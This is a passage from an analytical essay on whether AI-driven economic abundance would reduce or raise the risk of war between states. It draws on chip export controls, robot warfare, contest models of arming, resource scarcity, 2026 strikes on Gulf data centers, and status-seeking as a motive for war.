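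The United States went the other way in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, including those that foreign factories make with American technology. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centers abroad, and a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this route. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Grinberg notes that China likewise blocked exports of certain rare-earth metals to the United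 States in 2025.

In Copeland's terms, each new restriction lowers China's estimate of *q*, the chance that trade will last. His theory then predicts that China will either try to become self-sufficient or use force. So far China has built up its own chip industry and has not attacked Taiwan. This is some evidence against the prediction of force, though four years is a short test. As Copeland himself pointed out, China also has a good reason for restraint, since an invasion could destroy the chip plants it wants.

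The controls weaken that reason. A country that cannot buy Taiwan's best chips loses less if a war destroys the plants that make them, and it may even gain if its rival depends on them more. But selling the chips would help China's armed forces as well as its economy, and Copeland concedes that open trade can help a rival catch up. An American promise to keep selling might not reassure China much, since a later president could break it. China therefore has reason to keep building its own chip plants whatever the United States says, and each successful plant will leave it less afraid of a cutoff and with less to lose from a war.

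## Who would bear the cost of war when machines do the fighting?

Besides risking its trade, a government that goes to war loses soldiers, exposes its cities and factories to attack, and has to pay for weapons long before the fighting starts. Anything that reduces these costs narrows the bargaining range, and AI could reduce some of them while making goods cheap. The costs restrain a government only if the people who decide on war feel them.

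### Wars without dead soldiers

Governments in rich countries have good reason to worry about casualties. The political scientist John Mueller found in *War, Presidents, and Public Opinion* (1973) that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler later found that Americans tolerate more deaths when they expect to win. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, adds that people are scarce relative to machines in advanced societies, so each death is a greater loss to them. Robots would spare these countries the losses they most want to avoid, so Gartzke expects conflict to become more frequent as machines replace soldiers.

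Survey experiments give this fear only modest support. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, showed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany a mock news story in which their own government planned to attack al Qaeda bases in Yemen. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 3.77 when paratroopers would carry out the attack and 4.00 when drones would. Stating explicitly that no soldiers would be at risk raised it only to 4.06. A reminder that drone strikes often kill civilians lowered support by more than a point. *Civilian casualties and public support for military action* similarly reports that in four experiments in the United States and Britain, support for using force was always lower when more foreign civilians died. Robots that replace a country's own soldiers can still kill foreign civilians, so this source of opposition could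 remain when machines do the fighting.

Even the small preference for drones may not mean that people are readier to fight. A government might choose drones because the target is too dangerous for troops, so people told about a drone strike may picture a more dangerous conflict than people told about a ground attack. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ruled out this inference by telling people that the weather had decided between drones and ground troops. Support for the two then did not differ.

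*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from the American research organization RAND, found that robots had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. But public opinion is only one of the things a government considers. The dissertation also models a confrontation between major powers over a third country, in which autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the odds of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits.

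Opinion could also shift as people get used to AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. In every country, the least popular use of military AI was a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Across all uses, though, the best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, which people made rich by AI would probably share. The questions were about weapons, so the results don't show whether the same people would support a war.

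Most of this evidence concerns attacks on enemies who have little ability to retaliate. If the United States and China fought mainly with machines, each could still strike the other's cities. Gartzke expects that sides that cannot hurt each other enough by destroying robots will be more tempted to attack civilians. He also thinks such wars would drag on, because a government that risks only machines reveals little about what it would sacrifice to win.

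More hopefully, a state may find it easier to forgive the loss of a machine. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Robots might therefore make clashes more frequent but each one less likely to escalate.

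### How much does destruction matter if rebuilding is fast?

If a war destroyed half of an economy's capital and halved its output, the economy would take about 23 years to regain its prewar size at 3 percent growth, less than three years at 30 percent, and one year if it doubled annually. With fast growth, a leader who compares the result with what the country had before the war would see terrible damage as a short delay. Drexler's argument for peace relies on this habit of comparing outcomes with the present, but here the habit makes war look less damaging.

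The damage looks much worse to a leader who compares the economy with a rival's. Suppose two economies of 100 both double every year, and an attack halves one of them. A year later, the damaged economy is back at 100, but the other has reached 200. After ten years they stand at 51,200 and 102,400. The damaged economy is far larger than before the war but still half the size of its rival, and it stays at half as long as both grow at the same rate. If growth is superexponential, it falls further behind.

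This result depends on growth not slowing as capital accumulates. Economists call the simplest model of this kind an AK model, because output is a fixed multiple *A* of the capital stock *K*. Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, uses one to compare countries at war. In the basic version, capital and output grow each year by

*s*(1 − *m*)*A* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of civilian income that the country invests, *m* is the share of output that goes to the military and *δ* is the share of capital that wears out. The capital stock does not appear in the formula, so a country that loses half of it grows no faster afterward. An economy of robots that build robots might behave like this, provided that it doesn't run short of materials or energy.

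By contrast, a bombed country that depends on human workers can grow quickly and catch up if its population is skilled, because its first new factories add a lot of output. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) cites studies showing that Japan, Germany and Vietnam escaped lasting economic damage from their wars. In Vietnam, the most heavily bombed regions were no poorer than the others 25 years later. Those countries had good institutions for recovery, and others have done worse. Another study cited in the book found that economies at war lose an average of 13 percent of output over the ten years after the fighting begins, compared with similar countries at peace.

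Automation could therefore make wartime losses easier to bear while making their effect on the balance of power last longer. If two states expected equal damage, each would fear little more than a year's delay. But a state that could destroy half of an equally matched rival's machines and keep all its own would gain a lasting two-to-one lead. That makes a one-sided strike more tempting and gives states more reason to fear one.

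The one-year figure is also too optimistic for a major war. An economy can double every year only if it has every kind of plant its machines need. An attack that destroyed the few plants making one essential component could stop growth altogether, even if most of the capital survived. A nuclear war would also kill many millions of people, and no rate of growth could reverse that loss.

### Would cheap weapons make arming cheap?

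States pay for arms in peacetime as well as in war, so it matters a great deal whether abundance would lighten that burden. Economists usually study arming with a contest model, in which each of two states wins a prize with a chance equal to its share of their total arms. If the prize is worth *V* and the states spend *a* and *b*, the first one can expect a net gain of

*V* × *a* / (*a* + *b*) − *a*.

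Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the rival spends 25. If the state also spends 25, it has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 25 after paying for its arms. Spending 35 would raise its chance to 58 percent but cut its expected gain to about 23, and spending 15 would cut it to 22.5. So 25 is its best choice, and the same reasoning applies to the rival. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and neither improves its odds. They would spend just as much if they divided the prize in proportion to their arms instead of fighting.

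In this model, abundance does not make deterrence cheap. If the prize grows to 1,000, each state spends 250. If robots then cut the price of a missile by nine-tenths, each state still spends the same amount and buys ten times as many missiles.

The tenfold increase depends on the prize growing with the economy. If the states dispute an island that stays worth 100 in goods, each keeps spending 25 on arms however rich it becomes, so the share of income it spends falls from 25 percent to 2.5 percent as its income rises from 100 to 1,000. States would also spend less if arms had a weaker effect on the outcome, for example because geography favored whichever state was defending.

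Most wealth is protected from seizure. Skaperdas and Vaidya's model assumes that law, custom or international agreements protect part of each side's income, so the two sides arm only to contest the rest. They put world military spending in 2023 at about 2.3 percent of output. Taken literally, the model would imply that less than 5 percent of the world's income was in dispute. Abundance would increase the share of output spent on arms only if it increased the share of income in dispute.

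The simple model also treats a dollar spent on arms as the same sacrifice at every income. In reality, that dollar comes out of consumption, and an extra dollar of consumption matters less to people as they get richer. Suppose that the value of consumption rises with its logarithm, as in the earlier calculations, and that two states dispute something with no market price, such as who governs an island. If each state values winning as much as a 22 percent rise in consumption, each spends about 5 percent of its income on arms, whatever that income is. Tenfold growth then brings tenfold spending on arms, even though the prize hasn't grown, because each dollar spent is a smaller sacrifice.

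How much a state arms also depends on what else it could do with its resources. In another of Skaperdas and Vaidya's models, each side can use its resources to produce goods or make weapons. The side that contributes more to production gives up more by arming, so it arms less and ends up with the smaller share. A leader in AI would have this disadvantage if its lead were in civilian industry, but not if the same systems also improved its weapons.

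Less destructive wars could require more arming to prevent them. Two disarmed states might agree to split the disputed income evenly, but one of them could then buy a few weapons and take everything. If fighting would destroy at least half of that income, the grab isn't worth making, and in Skaperdas and Vaidya's model both can safely stay disarmed. If it would destroy less, each must keep enough arms to make an attack unprofitable. Their formula gives these minimums:

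| Share of the disputed income that war would destroy | Least each side must spend on arms to keep the peace, as a share of that income |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Nothing |
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 20% |

A nuclear war belongs in the top row, although real nuclear powers are far from disarmed. A short robot war over an uninhabited island might belong near the bottom. If such wars became possible, the two sides might need larger arsenals to keep the peace they have now.

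### When leaders gain and their countries lose

The discussion so far has treated each state as a single decision-maker who feels all of its gains and losses. The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli dropped this assumption in *Political Bias and War* (2007). They define political bias as the ratio of the leader's share of a war's gains to the leader's share of its costs. A leader with a ratio of 1 wants war only when the country as a whole would profit, but a leader with a higher ratio may want a war that would make the country poorer.

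In a simple example, two equal countries each have an even chance of winning a war. The winner takes 30 from the loser, and each side loses another 10 to the fighting. Each country can expect to win 15 and lose 25, so war leaves it 10 worse off on average. But if one country's leader keeps 20 percent of whatever it wins and bears only 5 percent of its losses, that leader can expect to gain 3 and lose 1.25, and so prefers war. The leader's bias, the ratio of those two shares, is 4, and any bias above 1.67 would make the leader prefer war here.

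Lowering the cost of fighting makes this problem worse. If robots cut that cost from 10 to 5, a bias of 1.33 is enough to make the leader want war. If fighting cost nothing, any leader who took slightly more of the gains than of the losses would want war. A country could therefore become more warlike just because its army had changed, even with the same leader and institutions.

Jackson and Morelli show that if neither leader is biased and both sides can rely on the agreement, some payment from one country to the other will always prevent war. With enough bias, no payment works. Two strongly biased leaders, for instance, might each demand a payment from the other to stay at peace, and they couldn't both receive one. A country may even benefit from choosing a biased leader, since a rival will pay more to satisfy someone who is willing to fight, so it is risky to assume that voters would always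 remove such leaders.

### If AI income goes to a few people

Concentrated wealth could reduce political bias, because rulers who own the machines also own much of what a war would destroy. If the leader in the example bore 15 percent of the losses instead of 5 percent, and still took 20 percent of the gains, the bias would fall from 4 to 1.33 and the leader would prefer peace. A dictator who owned the whole economy would have a bias of 1, and might still start a war for glory, but would have no financial reason to start one that lost money.

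The danger is greater when one group gains from a war and another pays for it. A mining company might expect to profit from captured territory while taxpayers fund the army that captures it. If AI made a few companies rich enough to sway a government, their owners could push for wars that would enrich them at little expense to themselves. Owners whose data centers lay within the enemy's range would have reason to oppose war, so the danger depends heavily on which companies have the influence.

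Rulers might also need the public less. Governments have often had to bargain with the people whose taxes and military service their wars required. A government that drew its income from automated industry and sent robots to fight would need little of either. Its people could still die in the enemy's counterattack, but they would have lost one of their main ways of preventing the war. This seems a more serious risk than any change in public opinion, because it would remain even if everyone opposed the war.

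Research on civil wars suggests that fighting depends on where income comes from as well as who receives it. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2011) models an economy in which people can either work or take what others have. In this model, higher wages reduce fighting because a fighter gives up more by not working. Higher income from capital or natural resources can increase fighting because there is more to take and wages may fall relative to the spoils.

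In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found both effects in Colombia. Violence increased in coffee-growing areas when coffee prices collapsed in the late 1990s and wages fell. Oil, which employs few people, had the opposite pattern. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that when the oil price rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 14 percent in the average oil-producing municipality. They also cite a study of 193 countries in which the discovery of a giant oilfield raised the chance of internal armed conflict by 5 to 8 percentage points within a few years, from a baseline of about 10 percent.

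The potato raised wages and lowered the value of land, and Europeans fought less. AI that replaced workers could do the reverse, leaving people with less to lose by fighting and more to seize. Property owners would then have some reason to share their wealth. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a model by the economist Herschel Grossman in which property owners choose to pay a tax that tops up workers' wages, because better-paid workers have less reason to rob them. Wage subsidies would be harder to use once few people had jobs. An unconditional cash payment may leave people less desperate, but they wouldn't lose it by fighting.

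These findings apply only partly to wars between states. Wages matter in a civil war because each person decides whether to join an armed group, whereas a state can conscript soldiers or build robots to fight. The Dal Bós' result also assumes that fighting is more labor-intensive than the rest of the economy. If robots did the fighting, the relevant cost would be the value of what they could have produced elsewhere. The effect of resource income applies more readily to states, because a government can want an oilfield as much as a rebel group can.

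The more likely danger for the United States and China is an indirect war. If AI destroyed the jobs a poorer country depended on, or made its mines suddenly valuable, that country could slide into civil war. The two powers might then back opposite sides with robots, without having to justify the deaths of their own soldiers to the public at home.

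## What would stay scarce, and do states fight over such things?

AI can make a mine or a stretch of desert suddenly valuable only if machines need it and cannot make more of it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists energy, compute, minerals, land, time and attention among the things that would stay scarce after AGI, even if productive intelligence did not. Some of these would always be scarce, but others might be scarce for only a few years, and a state has little reason to fight for something that will soon be cheap.

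### Goods that growth cannot multiply

In *What is a positional good?* (2025), the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal returns to a distinction that Fred Hirsch drew in 1976. Most goods are scarce today, but inventions keep making them more available. Others are fixed or nearly fixed in supply. The limit may be physical, since nobody can produce another Old Master or natural landscape, or social, as when too many people move to a pleasant suburb and crowd it. Hirsch called all goods of this second kind positional, though many economists now use the term more narrowly, for goods whose value depends on what other people have.

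Growth doesn't help people share a fixed good. If two homes are for sale in an attractive neighborhood, they go to the two highest bidders. If every bidder were a thousand times richer, the price would be higher and the same two people would move in. In *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026), Tyssedal argues that AI cannot end scarcity, and fixed goods are the clearest reason to agree. A harbor or a mountain pass will still belong to one country or another, despite Hassabis's hope that resources will stop being zero-sum.

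Two of Tyssedal's qualifications make this less bleak. Fixed supply matters only when people want more of a good than there is, so nobody competes for seawater, and only when the good has no substitute. Control of a particular strait has none. Sunny desert land is also fixed in supply, but a state that wants it for electricity can use wind, nuclear plants or a different desert instead.

### How far growth could go on Earth

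The researcher Carl Shulman thinks an automated economy would keep growing until it reached physical limits. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he says sunlight delivers roughly 10,000 times as much energy to the top of the atmosphere as people now use. Capturing 5 or 10 percent of that sunlight would provide about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, each person's share could power 50,000 AI workers. Alternatively, it could power 10,000 robots that each used as much energy as a human body.

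Waste heat is the hardest limit to engineer around. Almost all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat faster only by getting warmer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which fusion plants produce half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth. The planet would then warm by about 25 degrees Celsius, even with no greenhouse gas emissions.

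That is about 5,000 times present energy use. Energy use would reach this level in a little over 30 years if it grew by 30 percent a year, or in about 12 if it doubled annually. A thousandfold increase, Drexler's factor, would already warm the planet by several degrees if all the extra energy came from fusion. Wealth could grow faster than energy use, though, especially if people spent much of it on things like software and entertainment.

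Hassabis counts on fusion to make energy almost free, but fusion adds heat to the planet. Solar panels largely avoid this problem because they mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they need space. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans could supply a hundred times the energy people use now. This assumes equipment that captures most of the light. Panels that converted a fifth of the light would have to cover about 7 percent of the oceans, an area larger than Africa's deserts. Much of that area would be outside any country's territory.

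No army can capture the Earth's capacity to lose heat, so it would be a strange thing to dispute. Governments could divide it by giving each country a quota, but each country would be tempted to exceed its share, and one that felt cheated might bomb a rival's power plants. Because heat is easy to divide into quotas, any failure of the agreement would be a commitment problem, meaning that countries could not credibly promise to stay within their quotas.

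Minerals look like a weaker limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that building enough solar plants for that hundredfold increase would take 20 billion tons of copper. Known and estimated deposits come to about 6.6 billion. But ordinary rock holds thousands of times more copper than the plants would need, at concentrations too low to be worth mining today. Cheap robots and energy would make poorer ore worth mining, and engineers might find ways to use less copper. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that it is hard to find a case in history where people used up all the available reserves of a valuable mineral.

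Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times Earth's solar energy and capacity to shed heat. Computers could run in orbit and send back only their results, such as designs for new drugs. This would eventually relieve the pressure on land and climate, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect races to grab resources in space and want governments to agree early on who may claim what. A state that reached the best orbits or asteroids first could use them to build the equipment for claiming more, which might leave latecomers with very little of an enormous total.

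### Shortages that last for years

Most of the shortages holding back AI today are of things people make. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it*, report that data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and were on track to use about 950 by 2030. The five largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to raise that by about 75 percent in 2026. They have the money but are waiting for grid connections, gas turbines and transformers. According to the International Energy Agency, these bottlenecks already limit growth in its more ambitious scenarios.

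Factories can make more turbines and transformers, and robots could build those factories faster. More production could also ease some shortages that look natural. China refines about 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, but other countries could build refineries. Data centers in drought-prone Texas used 49 billion gallons of water in 2025 and might need about eight times as much by 2030. Desalination could supply that water if energy became cheap. Permits and public opposition may delay a power line longer than any lack of materials, and AI can't simply remove that opposition.

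Compute is harder to classify. Shulman notes that an advanced chip costing tens of thousands of dollars already does about as much computation as a human brain. If AI software used it as well as a skilled person uses a brain, and worked around the clock at $100 an hour, the chip would earn nearly $900,000 a year. Demand for chips would be high at that rate of return, but ten million new ones would add only ten million workers to a world of 8 billion people. Compute could therefore stay scarce for years after AGI, even with chip plants running at full capacity.

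Whether AI chips would stay scarce permanently depends on demand. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models two possibilities. In one, people want a fixed amount of AI output, and better technology lets the same chips produce it using less and less of their capacity. The income from owning chips then falls almost to zero, even though nobody has built more of them. In the other, the chips put a hard limit on output, and people want more than that limit allows. Chip owners then keep earning a high income, which rose by about a third in Song's simulation.

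A temporary shortage is a poor reason for conquest. If an invader needed two years to capture a chip industry and restart it, a three-year shortage would leave it one year to profit. But a state that wants to stay ahead during those three years has a reason to keep chips from its rival, by restricting exports or destroying the chips. Taiwan is the obvious concern, although China claimed the island long before the chip plants were built.

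### When growth makes land more valuable

The supply of some resources will stay fixed however long a state waits. Whether growth makes them more important depends on how well other things can replace them.

Imagine an economy with two inputs, machines and land, in which landowners receive 5 percent of all income. Robots then build ten times as many machines, while the amount of land stays the same. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. If land becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machines, producers cut their use of land relative to machines by 2 percent when *σ* is 2, but by only half a percent when *σ* is 0.5.

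If the number of machines grows by a factor *g*, the ratio of land income to machine income changes by a factor of

*g*<sup>(1 − *σ*)/*σ*</sup>.

Landowners start with 5 percent of income, so the ratio of their income to the rest is 5 to 95. With an elasticity of 0.5, that ratio rises tenfold to 50 to 95, and their share grows to about 34 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio falls by about two-thirds, and their share drops to about 1.6 percent. With an elasticity of exactly 1, their share stays at 5 percent.

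| Growth in machines | Total output, elasticity 0.5 | Land's share, elasticity 0.5 | Total output, elasticity 2 | Land's share, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6.9-fold | 34% | 9.3-fold | 1.6% |
| 100-fold | 17-fold | 84% | 91-fold | 0.5% |
| 1,000-fold | 19.6-fold | 98% | 906-fold | 0.2% |

When land is hard to replace, output stays below twenty times its starting level, however many machines the robots build. So a world in which landowners take almost everything would fall far short of the thousandfold increase in wealth that Drexler describes. It would still be far richer than ours, and its governments would have strong reason to want more land.

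The elasticity also affects how easily two states could settle a dispute over land. In the first bargaining example, war cost the two sides a total of 20 over a prize of 100, so the bargaining range was 20 percent of the prize. Now suppose the prize is land, its value rises with the income it earns, and the cost of war rises with total output. After tenfold growth in machines, an elasticity of 0.5 makes the land about 48 times as valuable but war only about 7 times as costly, so the range shrinks to about 3 percent of the prize. With an elasticity of 2, the land becomes 3 times as valuable and war 9 times as costly, so the range widens to about 61 percent.

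Nobody knows which elasticity would fit an automated economy. Vertical farms could replace fields if electricity were cheap enough, and aluminum can already replace copper in many cables. AI that was good at materials research would find more substitutes. But substitutes take time to develop and build, so land and minerals could become very valuable in the first years of rapid growth and lose much of that value later. If so, the danger of war over them would be greatest in those first years.

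The effect also depends on what AI improves. Potatoes made each acre yield more food, which is a little like adding land, and land lost value. AI that bred better crops could also lower the value of land. But if AI only added robots, they would need space and materials to work with, so land would become more valuable unless they could easily do without it.

Land rents depend on consumers as well as producers. In another part of Song's model, people divide their money between automated goods, a fixed good such as land, and everything else. Automation raises land rents only if people spend less in total on automated goods. If a household spends 60 of its income of 100 on automated goods and their price falls by nine-tenths, buying five times as many costs 30, which frees another 30 for things like a better location. Buying twelve times as many costs 72, which leaves less for land than before.

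People who soon have enough cheap goods would have more money left to bid up the price of land than people who keep wanting new gadgets. This is a problem for the abundance argument, in which the same easily satisfied people are supposed to be less inclined to fight over goods.

### Have states fought over oil?

Oil is the best-studied case of a valuable resource whose location is fixed by nature. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *The geography of interstate resource wars*, measured how far oilfields lie from the borders between pairs of countries. Their theory predicts more conflict when oil is close to the border, since even a short advance could capture it. It also predicts more conflict when oil is unevenly distributed between the two countries, because if both have oilfields near the border, each has something to lose as well as gain.

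In *Asymmetric oil*, Caselli and colleagues report that conflict between two neighboring countries is three to four times as likely when only one has oil, and has it near their shared border, as when neither has any. Geology determines where oil lies, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of rich and poor states. It is still imperfect, because governments choose where to explore and have sometimes drawn borders with oil in mind. The finding is also weak evidence about a direct war between the United States and China, which share no border.

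The timing of resource wars may depend on how much less people buy when the price rises. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) models a country that might attack another to take a resource that is running out. If a 1 percent price rise reduces purchases by only half a percent, a 10 percent fall in supply raises the price by about 23 percent, and the smaller supply sells for 11 percent more in total. The resource therefore becomes more valuable as it runs down, which strengthens the incentive to attack and may make war inevitable. If a 1 percent price rise instead reduces purchases by 2 percent, the same fall in supply lowers the resource's total value by about 5 percent, and the attacker has less to gain by waiting.

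Competing oil companies raise the risk of war in this model, because none of them considers how its pumping affects that risk. The government that owns the oil can sometimes keep the peace by controlling prices and slowing extraction. In other cases, such controls cause a war that an open market would have avoided, because neither country can commit to how it will act later and both have reasons to arm. Land doesn't run out as oil does, but rapid growth would make it scarcer relative to everything else. If buyers couldn't easily do without it, its value would rise year after year, much as oil's does in the model.

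The historical record is more reassuring than the theory. The political scientist Emily Meierding examined a century of violence between states for *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020) and found that countries have not launched major wars to get oil. Even the strongest held back because they would have had to invade and occupy the territory, face retaliation from other states and accept damage to their relations with oil companies. Her cases include the Falklands War and the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay, both of which people have blamed on oil. She thinks the idea of oil wars is popular partly because it combines need and greed, two explanations people find easy to believe.

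Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is the hardest case for this view, since Iraq plainly wanted Kuwait's oil and money, whatever else it wanted. Japan's war in 1941 also had a lot to do with oil, but Copeland's account suggests that the fear of being unable to buy oil may be more dangerous than the wish to own it.

Meierding's findings are compatible with those of Caselli and colleagues. If two neighbors had a 0.5 percent chance of conflict each year, oil near the border might raise it to between 1.5 and 2 percent. That is a large relative increase, but most years would still be peaceful. Conflict can also mean something much smaller than a major war, and oil may worsen a quarrel that began over something else. Most likely, valuable resources make bad relations worse but seldom start a great war by themselves.

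This restraint might not last in an automated economy. Two of the obstacles Meierding describes could shrink sharply. Robots could make occupation easier, and a conqueror with capable AI might no longer need foreign companies to run the oilfields. Retaliation by other states would still be a serious deterrent, especially if they had nuclear weapons. In her concluding chapter, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, Meierding leaves open whether states will behave differently if oil prices change, and asks why oil differs from other resources that empires did set out to seize. Land that an automated economy badly needed might resemble those resources more than oil.

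### Data centers in the Iran war

The 2026 war in the Middle East was an early test of whether states fight over the new scarce assets. According to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*, Iran fired drones and missiles at the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and other Gulf states after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The war did not begin over data centers, but at the start of March drones hit two of Amazon's in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

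The damage disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind of war*, reports that the strikes were probably the first deliberate air attacks on data centers. An Iranian news agency said that Iran had struck the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its software on Amazon's cloud, including an AI model for some intelligence tasks, but it isn't known whether the strikes affected any of it.

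*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the British defense institute RUSI, says the strikes in the Emirates were highly likely to be deliberate. It suggests three reasons for them: to make the Gulf look unsafe to foreign investors, to warn companies and countries that support the American military, and to make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. None of these involves taking the computers. RUSI also doubts that Iran knew whether these particular buildings were doing any military work.

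Iran used energy in a similar way. RUSI describes closing the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, as Iran's main means of imposing economic costs. Iran gained no oil from the closure but kept other countries from getting theirs. In both cases the scarce asset was a target or a source of pressure, and there is no sign that Iran fought to acquire it.

One war can't settle the question, particularly since Iran had little prospect of capturing and running data centers across the Gulf. But it does show that data centers are much easier to damage than to seize. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told reporters that an attacker can shut one down by destroying some of its cooling equipment, and he expects more attacks as AI becomes more important. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions, which limits what an attacker can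 achieve by hitting one site. Moving did not fully solve the problem, though. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* describes a later strike in Bahrain and quotes Amazon as saying its Emirates region could not reliably support customers.

Cheap land and energy had drawn these data centers to the Gulf, where developers also plan what would be the largest AI site outside the United States. Sites like that are scarce, and a great power may prefer to rent them from a friendly country than to conquer one. But that gives the great power's enemies a reason to attack the host. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, warns that wars fought with drones and robots could spread as each side tries to destroy the distant computers that control the other's machines.

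## Would states fight over rank when everyone is rich?

Rank is scarce by definition, because only one state can be the most respected, however rich the world becomes. Another state can take that place only by displacing the state that holds it. Rank is therefore a positional good in the narrower sense, since its value depends on a state's position relative to others. Land and minerals are scarce too, because nature limits their supply, but people can often use less of them or find substitutes.

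### Why growth can't add first places

Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976, chapter "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity") that no amount of growth could satisfy people's wish for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. A richer country can give everyone a better education, but it still has only one prime minister. Hirsch expected people to spend a growing share of their income on such positional goods as they got richer.

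*Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, questions the expectation that richer societies will chase status more. People may tire of ordinary goods faster than they tire of status, but growth also raises the price of status because rivals have more to spend too. This rise in price could outweigh the shift in what people want.

Whether rich states would fight over rank depends on how quickly extra goods lose their value. In the contest model used earlier for arms spending, two states with logarithmic utility (a risk-aversion index of 1) spent about 5 percent of their income on a prize with no market price, however rich they became. If the prize is first place and the index is 1.4, meaning extra goods lose value faster, that share rises to about 41 percent once the states are a thousand times richer.

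Abundance would also make the economic losses from war hurt less. At an index of 1.4, losing a tenth of its income would hurt a country only about a sixteenth as much once it was a thousand times richer, while first place would matter as much as ever. So the same assumption that strengthened Drexler's argument about shares of wealth makes a war over rank more tempting. Deaths would not hurt less, because a rich person loses at least as much by dying as a poor one. A war over rank would therefore be most tempting if it destroyed many machines but killed few people.

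### What status is and who grants it

*Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) describes status as a position relative to some comparison group that affects who defers to whom. A state has status only if other states recognize that status and expect one another to do so. A government can build an aircraft carrier by itself, but other governments decide whether to treat its country as a great power.

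Some kinds of status are easier to share than first place. If status means belonging to a large club, the members may lose little by admitting one more. A rising state that wants to join the club is therefore easier to satisfy than one that wants to rank first.

Richard Ned Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War* (2010), describes great-power status as something powerful states confer on each other. Lin (2021), in *Challenges from Below*, adds that a rising power also cares whether smaller states defer to it. Using an automated analysis of Chinese foreign ministry documents, Lin argues that provocation by smaller states is an important source of a rising power's discontent, especially early in its rise.

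Status is useful, since a state that others defer to can often get its way without fighting. But people also enjoy it for its own sake. States have no feelings, as Lebow acknowledges, but their leaders and citizens take pride in national victories and feel national humiliations as their own. Governments have spent vast sums on colonies, national airlines and space exploration, often without expecting any material gain. Abundance would make status less attractive to leaders who wanted it only for the goods it brought, but it would not weaken a desire for status itself.

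### Lebow's count of motives

Lebow studied how often states have gone to war for standing, his word for their rank among other states. He listed 94 wars since 1648 that killed at least 1,000 combatants and involved at least one great or rising power. He used histories and some original documents to decide who had started each war and why. He assigned some wars more than one motive, for a total of 107 motives.

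| Motive | Times counted | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 58% | The United States against Spain, 1898 (also security) |
| Security | 19 | 18% | The Soviet Union against Finland, 1939 |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% | Austria against Prussia, eighteenth century |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% | The takeover of Egypt, 1882 (also standing) |
| Other | 7 | 7% | Hitler's wars in Europe |

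If these figures are roughly right, the abundance argument addresses a motive that was already rare. Most of the wars for material interest took place before 1800, when rulers thought the world's wealth was fixed. Lebow thinks such wars declined once leaders learned that trade and investment could enrich both sides. Hassabis hopes AI will keep resources from being zero-sum, but if Lebow is right, great powers largely gave up fighting over wealth once they no longer believed it was zero-sum.

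The count has serious weaknesses. It depends on one scholar's reading of other people's motives, and he had a theory to defend, though Lebow says he favored rival motives wherever he could. For example, he counted Germany and Austria in 1914 under both standing and security, though he thinks standing mattered more. He also admits that counting only the states that started wars makes security look less important, because the states they attacked were fighting mainly for their safety. Hitler's wars fall under "other", so the count is little help in explaining the deadliest war in history. Lebow also gives conflicting totals, crediting rising powers with starting 29 wars in one passage and 16 in another.

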